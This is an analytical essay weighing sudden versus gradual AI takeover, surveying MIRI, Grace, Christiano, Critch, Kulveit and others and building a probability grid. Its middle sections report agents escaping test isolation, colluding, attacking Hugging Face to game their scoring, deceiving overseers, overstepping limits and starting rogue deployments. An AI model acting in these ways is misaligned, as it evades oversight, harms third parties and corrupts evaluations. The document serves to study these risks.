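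Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among them on one independent index. Such models limit how far a company can get ahead of the rest of the world, and they give others something to defend themselves with. But this limit is loose. If the leaders' research became ten times as fast and open developers didn't speed up, a six-month lag would grow to five years' worth of progress at today's pace. Few people also have the chips to run a million copies of a model they download.

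Only a few organizations can pay for the computing that the best models need. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put xAI's Colossus 2 first in September, with an estimated 946 megawatts. At full power all year, it would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours, under 2% of the 485 terawatt-hours that all the world's data centers used in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). Yet xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, made neither of the top two models. So the need for computing limits the possible winners to a few companies but doesn't determine which of them would win. It also means that an AI that escaped from its developer would have to get hold of chips that other people own and monitor.

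Unreleased models are the main source of uncertainty here. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. One company may already be well ahead without outsiders knowing. Secrecy also protects a lead, because rivals can't use the model to study it. Still, that both companies have such models suggests the race is close in private too.

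### Whether a leader would take over

A system with a decisive advantage could take over, but it might not. MIRI argues that a superintelligent AI very probably would, because it would very likely pursue goals, and those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. MIRI expects a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction.

MIRI cites Go as evidence that AI can pass quickly through the human range. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and within three days played better than any human. But Go has exact rules, and a program can play against itself millions of times. An AI can't practice seizing a country this way, so Go is better evidence of how fast AI could improve at mathematics or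 programming than at politics or war.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train an AI without understanding the result, so they cannot choose its goals, and that a superintelligence with strange goals would use resources that people need to live. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer and spreads in secret until it no longer needs people. They present this as one possible path and think the ending is easier to predict than the route, just as a chess player can expect to lose to the best program without knowing its moves in advance.

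The argument for extinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't require a single winner. Five superintelligent systems with the wrong goals could be as deadly as one. A reader can accept the whole argument and still think a sudden takeover by one system is unlikely, because the case for one developer getting far ahead rests on separate premises.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that AI systems would have the kind of goals that lead to a takeover. An agent that maximizes something has a reason to control anything that might help, which could mean every resource in reach. But a system can pursue an aim without going to such lengths. Systems could range from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Grace imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting, and never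 considers manipulating everybody's brains with nanotechnology. If systems that go to extremes are hard to use safely, customers have a reason to avoid them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Grace also argues that an AI's values may end up close enough to human ones. Yudkowsky had warned that leaving out a single value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child working from memory might do that, but AI systems trained on many pictures of faces almost never do.

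The behavior of AI agents so far partly supports each side. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. This is worse than what Grace's rule-following employee would do. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An AI that cheats to pass a test might not try to take over the world unless doing so would help it pass.

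### How states might respond

Hanson's remark about having a year to destroy the AI assumes that someone is watching and able to act. Governments have strong reasons to watch. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* discusses how AI could bring military dominance through drone swarms, cyber weapons or weapons nobody has thought of yet. MAIM, or mutual assured AI malfunction, is the idea that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to dominance. If that threat is credible, a visible lead is dangerous to its holder, so leads should stay small.

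States might also make a single winner more likely. A government that feared a foreign lead could merge its country's AI companies into one project, which would remove the nearest competitors and hide the work from everyone else. Mowshowitz notes that competition between states is a likely motive for risking a loss of control. Kokotajlo and many co-authors instead propose a plan, "AI 2040", in which, as Lawfare describes it, the United States and China delay superintelligence by being extremely open with each other about their AI research.

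Sabotage and treaties take time. They could well prevent a single winner if takeoff lasted two years, but if it lasted only a few weeks, governments might not even agree on what was happening. A state that captured the leading project might also control it only in name.

### Whether copies would act together

The leading developer's model runs as thousands or millions of copies. If those copies would not cooperate, even a very capable model might be no more dangerous than a crowd of strangers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the best real example so far.

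In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on computer security tasks, some of them impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim was to learn how the test would score them so they could fool it. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model.

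The agents cooperated to a surprising degree. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and many of those passed parts of it on. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but gave the group useful information. When the attack was growing fastest, over 90% of the agents active on the message board soon joined it, even though they recognized it as unethical and outside their task. This group comes close to counting as one system under the rule that copies do so if they share goals and act together.

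There are also reasons not to read too much into it. The agents had nearly the same problem to solve, so helping the group usually helped each member. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their behavior. They didn't always coordinate well, and they sometimes came into conflict. The attack faded when many runs ended, including those of its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on an AI model to search the records, and they warn that it may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

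The other 5% of the attackers were copies of a different OpenAI model. The agents exchanged tools and findings in ordinary text, although Yudkowsky had expected different AIs to have great difficulty sharing what they knew. This kind of exchange makes it easier both for copies of one model to act together and for different systems to form coalitions. Cooperation among AIs therefore adds more to the chance that they would outmatch people than to the chance that one system would outmatch the rest.

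Cooperating for a few days is also much easier than holding on to power. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without anyone knowing, so METR may not have seen the worst cases.

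These agents dated from early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that developers could no longer guarantee that agents wouldn't swarm and escape from their test environments. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. It could be the last if agents become good at strategy and stealth before developers learn to stop them from cooperating, because the next large group of copies could then be much harder to notice.

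## Judging how control could be lost gradually or to many systems

Close competition between AI developers makes it harder for one system to dominate, but people could still lose control as several companies put comparable AI systems to work in every part of society. Four accounts explain how this might happen, but they disagree about whether the AI has to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend.

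### Measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) has two parts. The first depends on how easily people can measure what they want. For example, someone can try many messages to find out which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but can't use this method to help Bob judge whether Alice would make a good leader, because the result may not show up for years. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so it helps much more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that aren't.

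As AI takes over more work, the measures used to judge that work stop matching its real aims. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating the people who complain. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers mislead them about what the money achieves. For a while, people notice and improve the measures. Eventually this becomes too complicated for people, so AI does it too, again guided by something measurable, and going back becomes very hard. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

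In the second part, some AI systems seek influence. Training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and a system seeking influence has good reason to score well. Favoring systems that seem cooperative may only produce systems that are good at seeming cooperative. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen but finds it very plausible by default. But developers change successful systems a little at a time, so they might arrive at roughly the right behavior before any system is clever enough to gain from seeking influence.

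The early signs would be isolated failures, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears. If people handle these small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that makes them act. The danger comes once society depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then cause a few systems to misbehave, which would disrupt others. Systems that had behaved well in order to gain influence would then no longer have a reason to. Control could also be lost without bloodshed, for example if military leaders gave an order and the automated army ignored it.

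Both parts require misaligned AI, though in the first part the only fault is that people gave it the wrong target. Both also require AI to be widely used before control is lost, which Christiano thinks is less likely the faster AI progresses. If takeoff is very fast, he expects the same problems to occur inside one laboratory.

### Companies that trade with each other

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario that starts with ordinary business software. Several technology companies sell an AI assistant that studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so automation spreads. Automated firms in construction, materials and utilities trade more and more with one another, and in time this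 "production web" can run without anything from outside it.

People's ways of stopping it disappear one by one. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them. Courts can't do much either, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.

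Critch tells the story in several ways, all with the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom until the others relax theirs. Critch compares the economy to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Competitive pressure similarly keeps the economy on course, so fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not change the outcome.

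In Critch's story, companies use up the water their shareholders drink because their AI doesn't truly serve those shareholders. The companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that developers tuned for productivity. Competition leads firms to adopt AI they don't understand and can't give up, but people die because that AI is misaligned. A milder version could happen with aligned AI, since companies that faithfully serve their owners can still ruin a shared resource, as fishing fleets have done. But the owners would suffer too, and they could vote for limits as long as governments could still enforce them.

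### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system rebelled. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control over institutions. People also have indirect influence, because companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. AI could make people unnecessary in each of these roles.

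In the economy, AI replaces workers first and then the people who make decisions. As wages shrink relative to the rest of the economy, companies have less reason to make what wage earners want. In culture, AI produces more of the stories, arguments and companionship. A culture that told people to stop working used to fade because its followers couldn't support themselves, but such a culture might thrive if AI does the work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critique by Tom Davidson of Forethought, accepts this point about culture but disputes much of the rest.

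Changes in the economy, culture or the state can speed up changes in the others. For example, AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and on media that makes it seem natural to leave decisions to AI, and governments could then relax the rules that slowed automation. These links could also help people keep control, since a government that still answers to voters can tax AI companies and protect human media. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that the three would change together, but weaker reasons to think that the change would be for the worse.

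They distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking share of a growing world, and absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their needs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people start with 90% of all income, and that their income grows by 5% a year while the whole economy grows by 30%. After twenty years their income is 2.7 times as high but makes up only 1.3% of the total. If AI companies have meanwhile bid up the price of land by 10% a year, people can afford only about 40% as much land as before. Something similar could happen with energy or food, and then relative disempowerment would become absolute.

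*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part to a short chain in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. No single AI causes this, so protection has to come mostly from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

### The example of taxation

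Taxation is one part of government where this could happen. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a country collects $100 billion a year in tax, with $70 billion coming from people's wages and spending and $30 billion from company profits. A strike that halved people's work and spending for a year would cost the government 35% of its revenue. Twenty years later, the country collects $300 billion, but only $15 billion of it depends on people's work. The same strike would now cost 2.5%. If one AI company pays 40% of all tax by then, its threat to leave puts a larger share of revenue at risk than the strike did originally.

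The tax office also changes. AI companies make millions of trades a day, which human auditors can't follow, so the office uses AI auditors. The companies' AI finds loopholes and the government's AI drafts rules to close them, until no legislator can understand the tax code. Then parliament considers a higher tax on AI companies. Its AI advisers correctly predict that the largest company would move abroad, so parliament drops the idea. Every system has worked as intended, but to reverse these changes, the country would have to shut down the systems that collect the money most of its people live on.

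*Gradual Disempowerment* also points out that protests have sometimes succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on the crowd, and that an automated police force might not refuse. *Position*, a 2025 version of the argument written for the machine learning conference ICML, concludes that governments funded mainly by AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens.

Oil-rich countries offer a partial test. Many of their governments need little tax from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so strong institutions can evidently survive when a government's money stops coming from citizens. Norway's government still needs people as soldiers, officials and workers, though, and advanced AI could replace them in all of these roles at about the same time.

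### Small failures that add up

Kasirzadeh gives an example, set in 2040, of the accumulative path, in which a modest shock finally brings down weakened institutions. In it, AI propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers have turned household devices against power grids, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust their institutions can't organize a recovery. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail under the unusual conditions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

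On Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, many AI systems each disrupt a few parts of society, and each disruption leaves society less able to repair the next. This doesn't require misaligned AI, because criminals, governments and careless companies can do the damage. On the decisive path, one superintelligence disrupts almost everything at once and nothing resists it effectively. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and a network of regulators who share data across industries to prevent an accumulative one.

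The argument is weakest on irreversibility. An attack on three continents is a very large shock, so the example doesn't show that a modest one would be enough. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the world is now far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but not that it is irreversible, because the world recovered.

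### Whether people would notice and push back

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could make better decisions and even increase people's effective control. Davidson also suggests that people could respond to the problems as they emerge, whereas in a sudden takeover or an AI-enabled coup the danger may become obvious only when it is too late.

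One reply is that an aligned AI has to be aligned with someone. The tax office's AI serves the tax office and a company's AI serves the company, and neither has to serve citizens. *Position* states that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to stop gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. A citizen's own AI might explain the problem well but refuse to help with illegal actions that would force the government to change.

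Davidson's objection is strong where people only need to understand what is happening, since AI could explain it to them. It is weaker where they also have to act together. Scientists warned about climate change for decades while emissions kept rising, because each country had reasons to leave the cuts to others.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the feedback loops in Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts only ever make things worse, so that society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful resistance. Real societies have movements and countermovements, and people act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. In the same way, the expectation of superintelligence could cause upheaval before superintelligence exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

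Public attention to gradual disempowerment grew in October 2026. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem", and a day later Futurism covered it in Landymore's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026). This coverage slightly supports Jedlička's view, but people who have heard of a danger may still be unable to stop it. Both Christiano and Critch expect some resistance. Christiano thinks popular movements for reform would be poorly directed, and in one of Critch's scenarios governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war. Resistance therefore makes a smooth decline less likely, but it could lead to either a successful correction or a violent struggle that people lose.

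### Whether owners would stay in charge

Owning property might keep people in control even if they no longer worked. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, raised this with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. If people own and operate all the AIs, the profits go to people, and humanity as a whole loses no income. In the earlier example, people's share of income would stay at 90% instead of falling to 1.3%.

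Duvenaud answers more broadly that competition leads to a race to the bottom even if everyone has a perfectly aligned AI. Ownership also depends on government enforcement. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has nothing to fall back on if the government stops protecting their property. An owner may also keep the title but lose the power that came with it. For example, Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has no say in how the government spends the money.

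The British example supports the other side too. Kings lost control of taxation partly through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war with Charles I and executed him, and James II later lost his throne. Owners who saw that they were losing power would probably fight to keep it as well, and with AI's help they might win.

If the owners of AI systems kept control of them, a few owners might end up with nearly everything. A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the process it describes would more likely concentrate power in some humans, or in plainly misaligned AIs, than disempower everyone. Rule by a few owners would be terrible for most people, but it would not be an AI takeover if those owners really controlled the AI.

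### How the loss becomes permanent

Several of these stories end with force. An army that ignores its generals is dangerous because it has the weapons, and Critch's factories are hard to close because they are well defended. If all the effective weapons are automated by the time people try to take back control, those people will face machines they can't beat. Gradual change may leave people unable to resist a seizure by AI systems, which would then prevent them from recovering control.

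This complicates the comparison with sudden takeover. A revolt by automated armies and companies ten years after AI passed human ability counts as a gradual loss, even if the revolt itself is quick. But if most of the AIs involved were copies of one model acting together, it would also be a slow takeover by a single system. A forecaster has to decide which category such cases belong in and count them only once.

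*Gradual Disempowerment* makes the best case that people could lose control without any AI seizing it. They might never try to take it back, because they would live comfortably, rely on AI for advice, and see no alternative they could agree on.

### Whether competition among AI systems protects people

Rival AI systems could protect people by exposing each other's misconduct, and customers could leave a supplier they distrusted. How much this helps depends on how many systems it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that five equally powerful systems each have an independent 20% chance of being misaligned.

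| Misaligned systems needed for a disaster | Chance of having that many |
|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67% |
| At least three | 5.8% |
| All five | 0.03% |

Having several systems is more dangerous if one misaligned system can do irreparable harm, for instance with a biological weapon, but much safer if the others can contain it. If all five share the same flaw because their developers used similar methods, however, the chance is 20% in every row.

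Even aligned systems can be dangerous when they serve rivals. In Critch's "flash war" scenario, two countries set up AI to detect attacks and promise to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if the system gives them false information. Critch also thinks factories that build more factories are more likely to spread across the Earth if many systems compete, because competition favors the fastest producers.

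Peace between AI systems may not include people either. When the systems in the flash economy divide up the Earth to avoid fighting, they agree only with each other. OpenAI's July test showed that copies of different models can cooperate in an attack.

Competition between employers helps workers because employers need them, but it didn't help horses once engines could do their work. People are better placed than horses were because they own property, vote and write the laws. Competition among AI systems can keep any one system from overriding those rights, but it can't substitute for the rights themselves. If AI systems also run the courts and the police, people need at least some of those systems to be reliably on their side, because otherwise competition only affects how the systems divide power among themselves.

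### Handing over control on purpose

People might also give up control deliberately. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes how common this idea has become among people who work on AI in San Francisco, who call it "handover". One employee of a major AI company said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

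The writer Scott Alexander has described several versions of handover. As Teslo reads him, he favors building a godlike AI, making sure it is fully aligned, and then letting it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo considers the AI 2040 plan the most concrete account of handover. Her main objections are that nobody knows how to confirm that such an AI is benevolent, that most of humanity has not consented, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean afterward.

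Davidson thinks that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. That view is reasonable if people can verify that the AI is aligned and can later reverse the handover. A permanent handover is much riskier, because people could never correct a mistake in the verification. They could instead hand over one kind of decision at a time and keep the power to take each one back, though competition might make that power hard to use, as it did in the taxation example.

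It can also be unclear whether a handover counts as an AI takeover, which requires AI to gain control against human wishes. A handover that most people freely agreed to would not count, even if it were permanent and unwise, but one that a few companies chose for everyone else would, at least from the point of view of those who had no say. Surveys and forecasts about "loss of control" may include both kinds.

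### What would be visible early

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track AI's share of the economy, how much of the content people consume comes from AI, and whether legislation is becoming too complex for people to understand. Each of the four accounts also implies its own signs to look for, and observations that would count against it.

| Account | Early sign | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
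| Christiano | Official figures improve while independent surveys don't | Auditors keep finding such gaps, and institutions close them |
| Critch | Automated firms trade mainly with each other, and regulators can't follow the trades | A regulator stops a large automated firm without causing shortages |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Governments depend less on taxes from people's work and pay less attention to voters | Voters keep their influence as wages shrink relative to profits |
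| Kasirzadeh | Each cyberattack or market crash spreads further and takes longer to repair | Recovery times stay the same or get shorter |

There is still little data on these signs. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. The article describes a broader loss of influence as a possibility that nobody has measured. The shift to supervision could give people more control over a larger amount of work, or it could leave them approving decisions they no longer understand until their employers stop paying them to do it.

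Companies and governments could check whether they are gradually losing control to AI by testing whether people can still take over from it. A tax office could turn off its AI auditors for a week each year and have its staff do the work, or hide deliberate errors in the AI's decisions and count how many the supervisors catch. If the staff did worse every year, people would be losing control even if their job titles, salaries and legal powers stayed the same.

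## Combining the estimates into one set of probabilities

The chance of a sudden takeover by one AI system is the product of three chances: that takeoff is fast, that one system then becomes dominant, and that people lose control to it. The same method gives the chance for each of the other three cells of the grid. The four results add up to the chance of an AI takeover of any kind, and they show how much of that total is sudden.

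### The grid as a calculation

All the inputs here are made up. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a fast takeoff, and that one system becomes dominant in 40% of fast takeoffs and 10% of slow ones.

| Cell | Chance of ending up there | Chance of losing control to AI there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one dominant system | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Fast, many systems | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | 30% | 7.2% |
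| Slow, one dominant system | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Slow, many systems | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% | 15% | 8.1% |

The total is 23.2%, and sudden takeover by one system makes up about 28% of it. The slow world with many systems is the safest of the four, but it contributes the most to the total because it is more than 50% likely.

The other 76.8% also includes bad outcomes, such as coups by people who stay in control of their AI. The grid's results apply only if a takeoff happens. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, every result falls by a fifth and the total drops to 18.6%, but the sudden share of that total stays at 28%. The adjustment for the empty sky works in much the same way.

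### Which input matters most

If one system becomes dominant in 80% of fast takeoffs instead of 40%, the chance of a sudden takeover by one system doubles to 12.8%, and its share of the total rises to about 52%. But the total only rises from 23.2% to 24.8%, because people were already likely to lose control in fast takeoffs where no system became dominant.

The next table halves and doubles each input in turn.

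| Input | Sudden share, halved / doubled | Total, halved / doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (40%) | 16% / 42% | 19.6% / 30.4% |
| One dominant system if fast (40%) | 14% / 52% | 22.4% / 24.8% |
| One dominant system if slow (10%) | 28% / 27% | 22.9% / 23.8% |
| Loss of control: fast, one (40%) | 16% / 43% | 20.0% / 29.6% |
| Loss of control: fast, many (30%) | 33% / 21% | 19.6% / 30.4% |
| Loss of control: slow, one (25%) | 29% / 26% | 22.5% / 24.7% |
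| Loss of control: slow, many (15%) | 33% / 20% | 19.2% / 31.3% |

The share of takeover probability assigned to a sudden takeover depends most on whether one system would dominate a fast takeoff. That question has very little effect on the total probability of takeover, which depends most on how dangerous a slow takeoff with many systems would be.

Some inputs are also more uncertain than others. The estimate for speed can at least start from a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated AI research with a fixed supply of chips and human labor, using data on recent progress, and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of runs. Such an acceleration can take years, so the chance of a fast takeoff from software alone should be lower. If 60% of these accelerations were fast, for example, it would be 29%. No comparable model exists for whether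 one system would dominate, and informed people could reasonably put that chance at 5% or 80%.

The inputs also depend on each other, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks the feedback loop is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, there is a 70% chance of a fast takeoff and a 70% chance that one system dominates it. If it is weak, both chances are 10%. Each chance averages 40%, and multiplying the averages would put 16% in the top cell, as before. But the correct figure is 25%, the average of 49% and 1%. This raises the chance of a sudden takeover by one system from 6.4% to 10%. A fast takeoff would also be evidence that the loop is strong, so this forecaster should put the chance of one system dominating a fast takeoff at 62.5%.

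### A Hanson-like and a Yudkowsky-like reader

Hanson expects the economy's next doubling time to be weeks or months, so a reader who shares his outlook could keep the 40% chance of a fast takeoff and lower only the chances of dominance. A reader who shares Yudkowsky's outlook would raise nearly every probability. Both readers are hypothetical, and their numbers are not Hanson's or Yudkowsky's own estimates.

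| | Original inputs | Hanson-like | Yudkowsky-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| One dominant system if fast / if slow | 40% / 10% | 3% / 2% | 80% / 50% |
| Loss of control | 15% to 40% | 15% to 40% | 95% in every cell |
| Sudden takeover by one system | 6.4% | 0.5% | 61% |
| All AI takeovers | 23.2% | 21.2% | 95% |

Doubting that one system will win makes a sudden takeover by one system very unlikely, but lowers the overall danger by only two percentage points. If the Yudkowsky-like reader adopted the other reader's figures for dominance, the chance of a sudden takeover by one system would fall from 61% to about 2%, but the overall danger would stay at 95%. The two readers could therefore settle the long argument over whether one system would dominate and still disagree completely about how dangerous AI is. A Hanson-like reader might also expect trade and law to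 protect people, and so lower the loss-of-control figures, which would widen the disagreement.

Real disputes seem to follow this pattern. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. On dominance, LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. The method involves a lot of guesswork, since 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated.

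### What researchers have estimated

The published survey closest to the grid is now history. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say which scenario was responsible. The choices were:

- a single hostile AI that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world
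- many AIs that seek influence and then fail catastrophically (the second part of Christiano's account)
- AIs that pursue easily measured goals (the first part)
- a war that AI made possible or worse
- deliberate misuse
- anything else

The median answer for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "anything else" it was 20%. These medians add up to at most 82.5%, rather than 100%, because a few very high answers raise an average but hardly affect a median. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents rated their confidence in their own answers at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

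AI takes over in the first three scenarios, to which the median respondent gave a combined 50%. The single hostile AI accounts for 20% to 25% of takeover risk by the medians and about a third by the averages. The 28% from the grid falls between the two, but its inputs are made up, so the agreement isn't evidence for any of these figures.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 people who had published in top AI venues how fast progress would be after human-level AI. Respondents gave explosive progress a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within thirty years, and these figures have stayed about the same since 2016. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of the survey, the latest in 2024. Using 20% as the chance of a fast takeoff would halve the probability of sudden takeover by one system to 3.2%. Even 20% may be too high, because two years is longer than the "days to months"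 that count as fast here. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the 25 leading researchers interviewed were divided on the question.

In a small pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. Tripling meant that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to assume that AI could outperform people on month-long open-ended research projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. They still disagreed about the consequences. For extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' medians were above 18% and the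 superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a tripling, or even a tenfold speed-up, did not close the gap.

A larger survey from mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also separates scenarios by speed. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. If progress is rapid, the figure is 10%, five times as high. In the grid, the difference is about twofold, with a 34% chance of losing control after a fast takeoff and 16% after a slow one.

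However, the two measure different things. The survey would count an engineered pandemic that left people in charge as a catastrophe, but not a gradual loss of control that left everyone alive and comfortable. "Rapid" there also means that AI matches or beats the best humans by 2030, whereas takeoff speed describes what happens after AI reaches that level. Neither of these newer surveys asked whether one system or many would be responsible, so they provide no estimate of the input that matters most for the sudden share.

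### How far to trust the forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd, who expected more progress than most, had forecast a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

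The researchers in the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey did even worse on mathematics. Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The 20% estimate for explosive progress within two years came from the same population of researchers.

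Some forecasting errors are smaller than they look. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a score of 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new model reached that score soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of them before the new model brought the total to five.

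Forecasters who expected a very fast takeoff have instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. At those rates, a one-year takeoff would take 16 to 18 months, without accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff.

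This record justifies putting the chance of a fast takeoff only somewhat above what the surveys suggest. If AI reaches human ability sooner than expected, takeoff starts sooner but isn't necessarily faster. Early arrival is evidence for a strong feedback loop only to the extent that AI's own work caused it, as METR thinks has happened at Anthropic recently.

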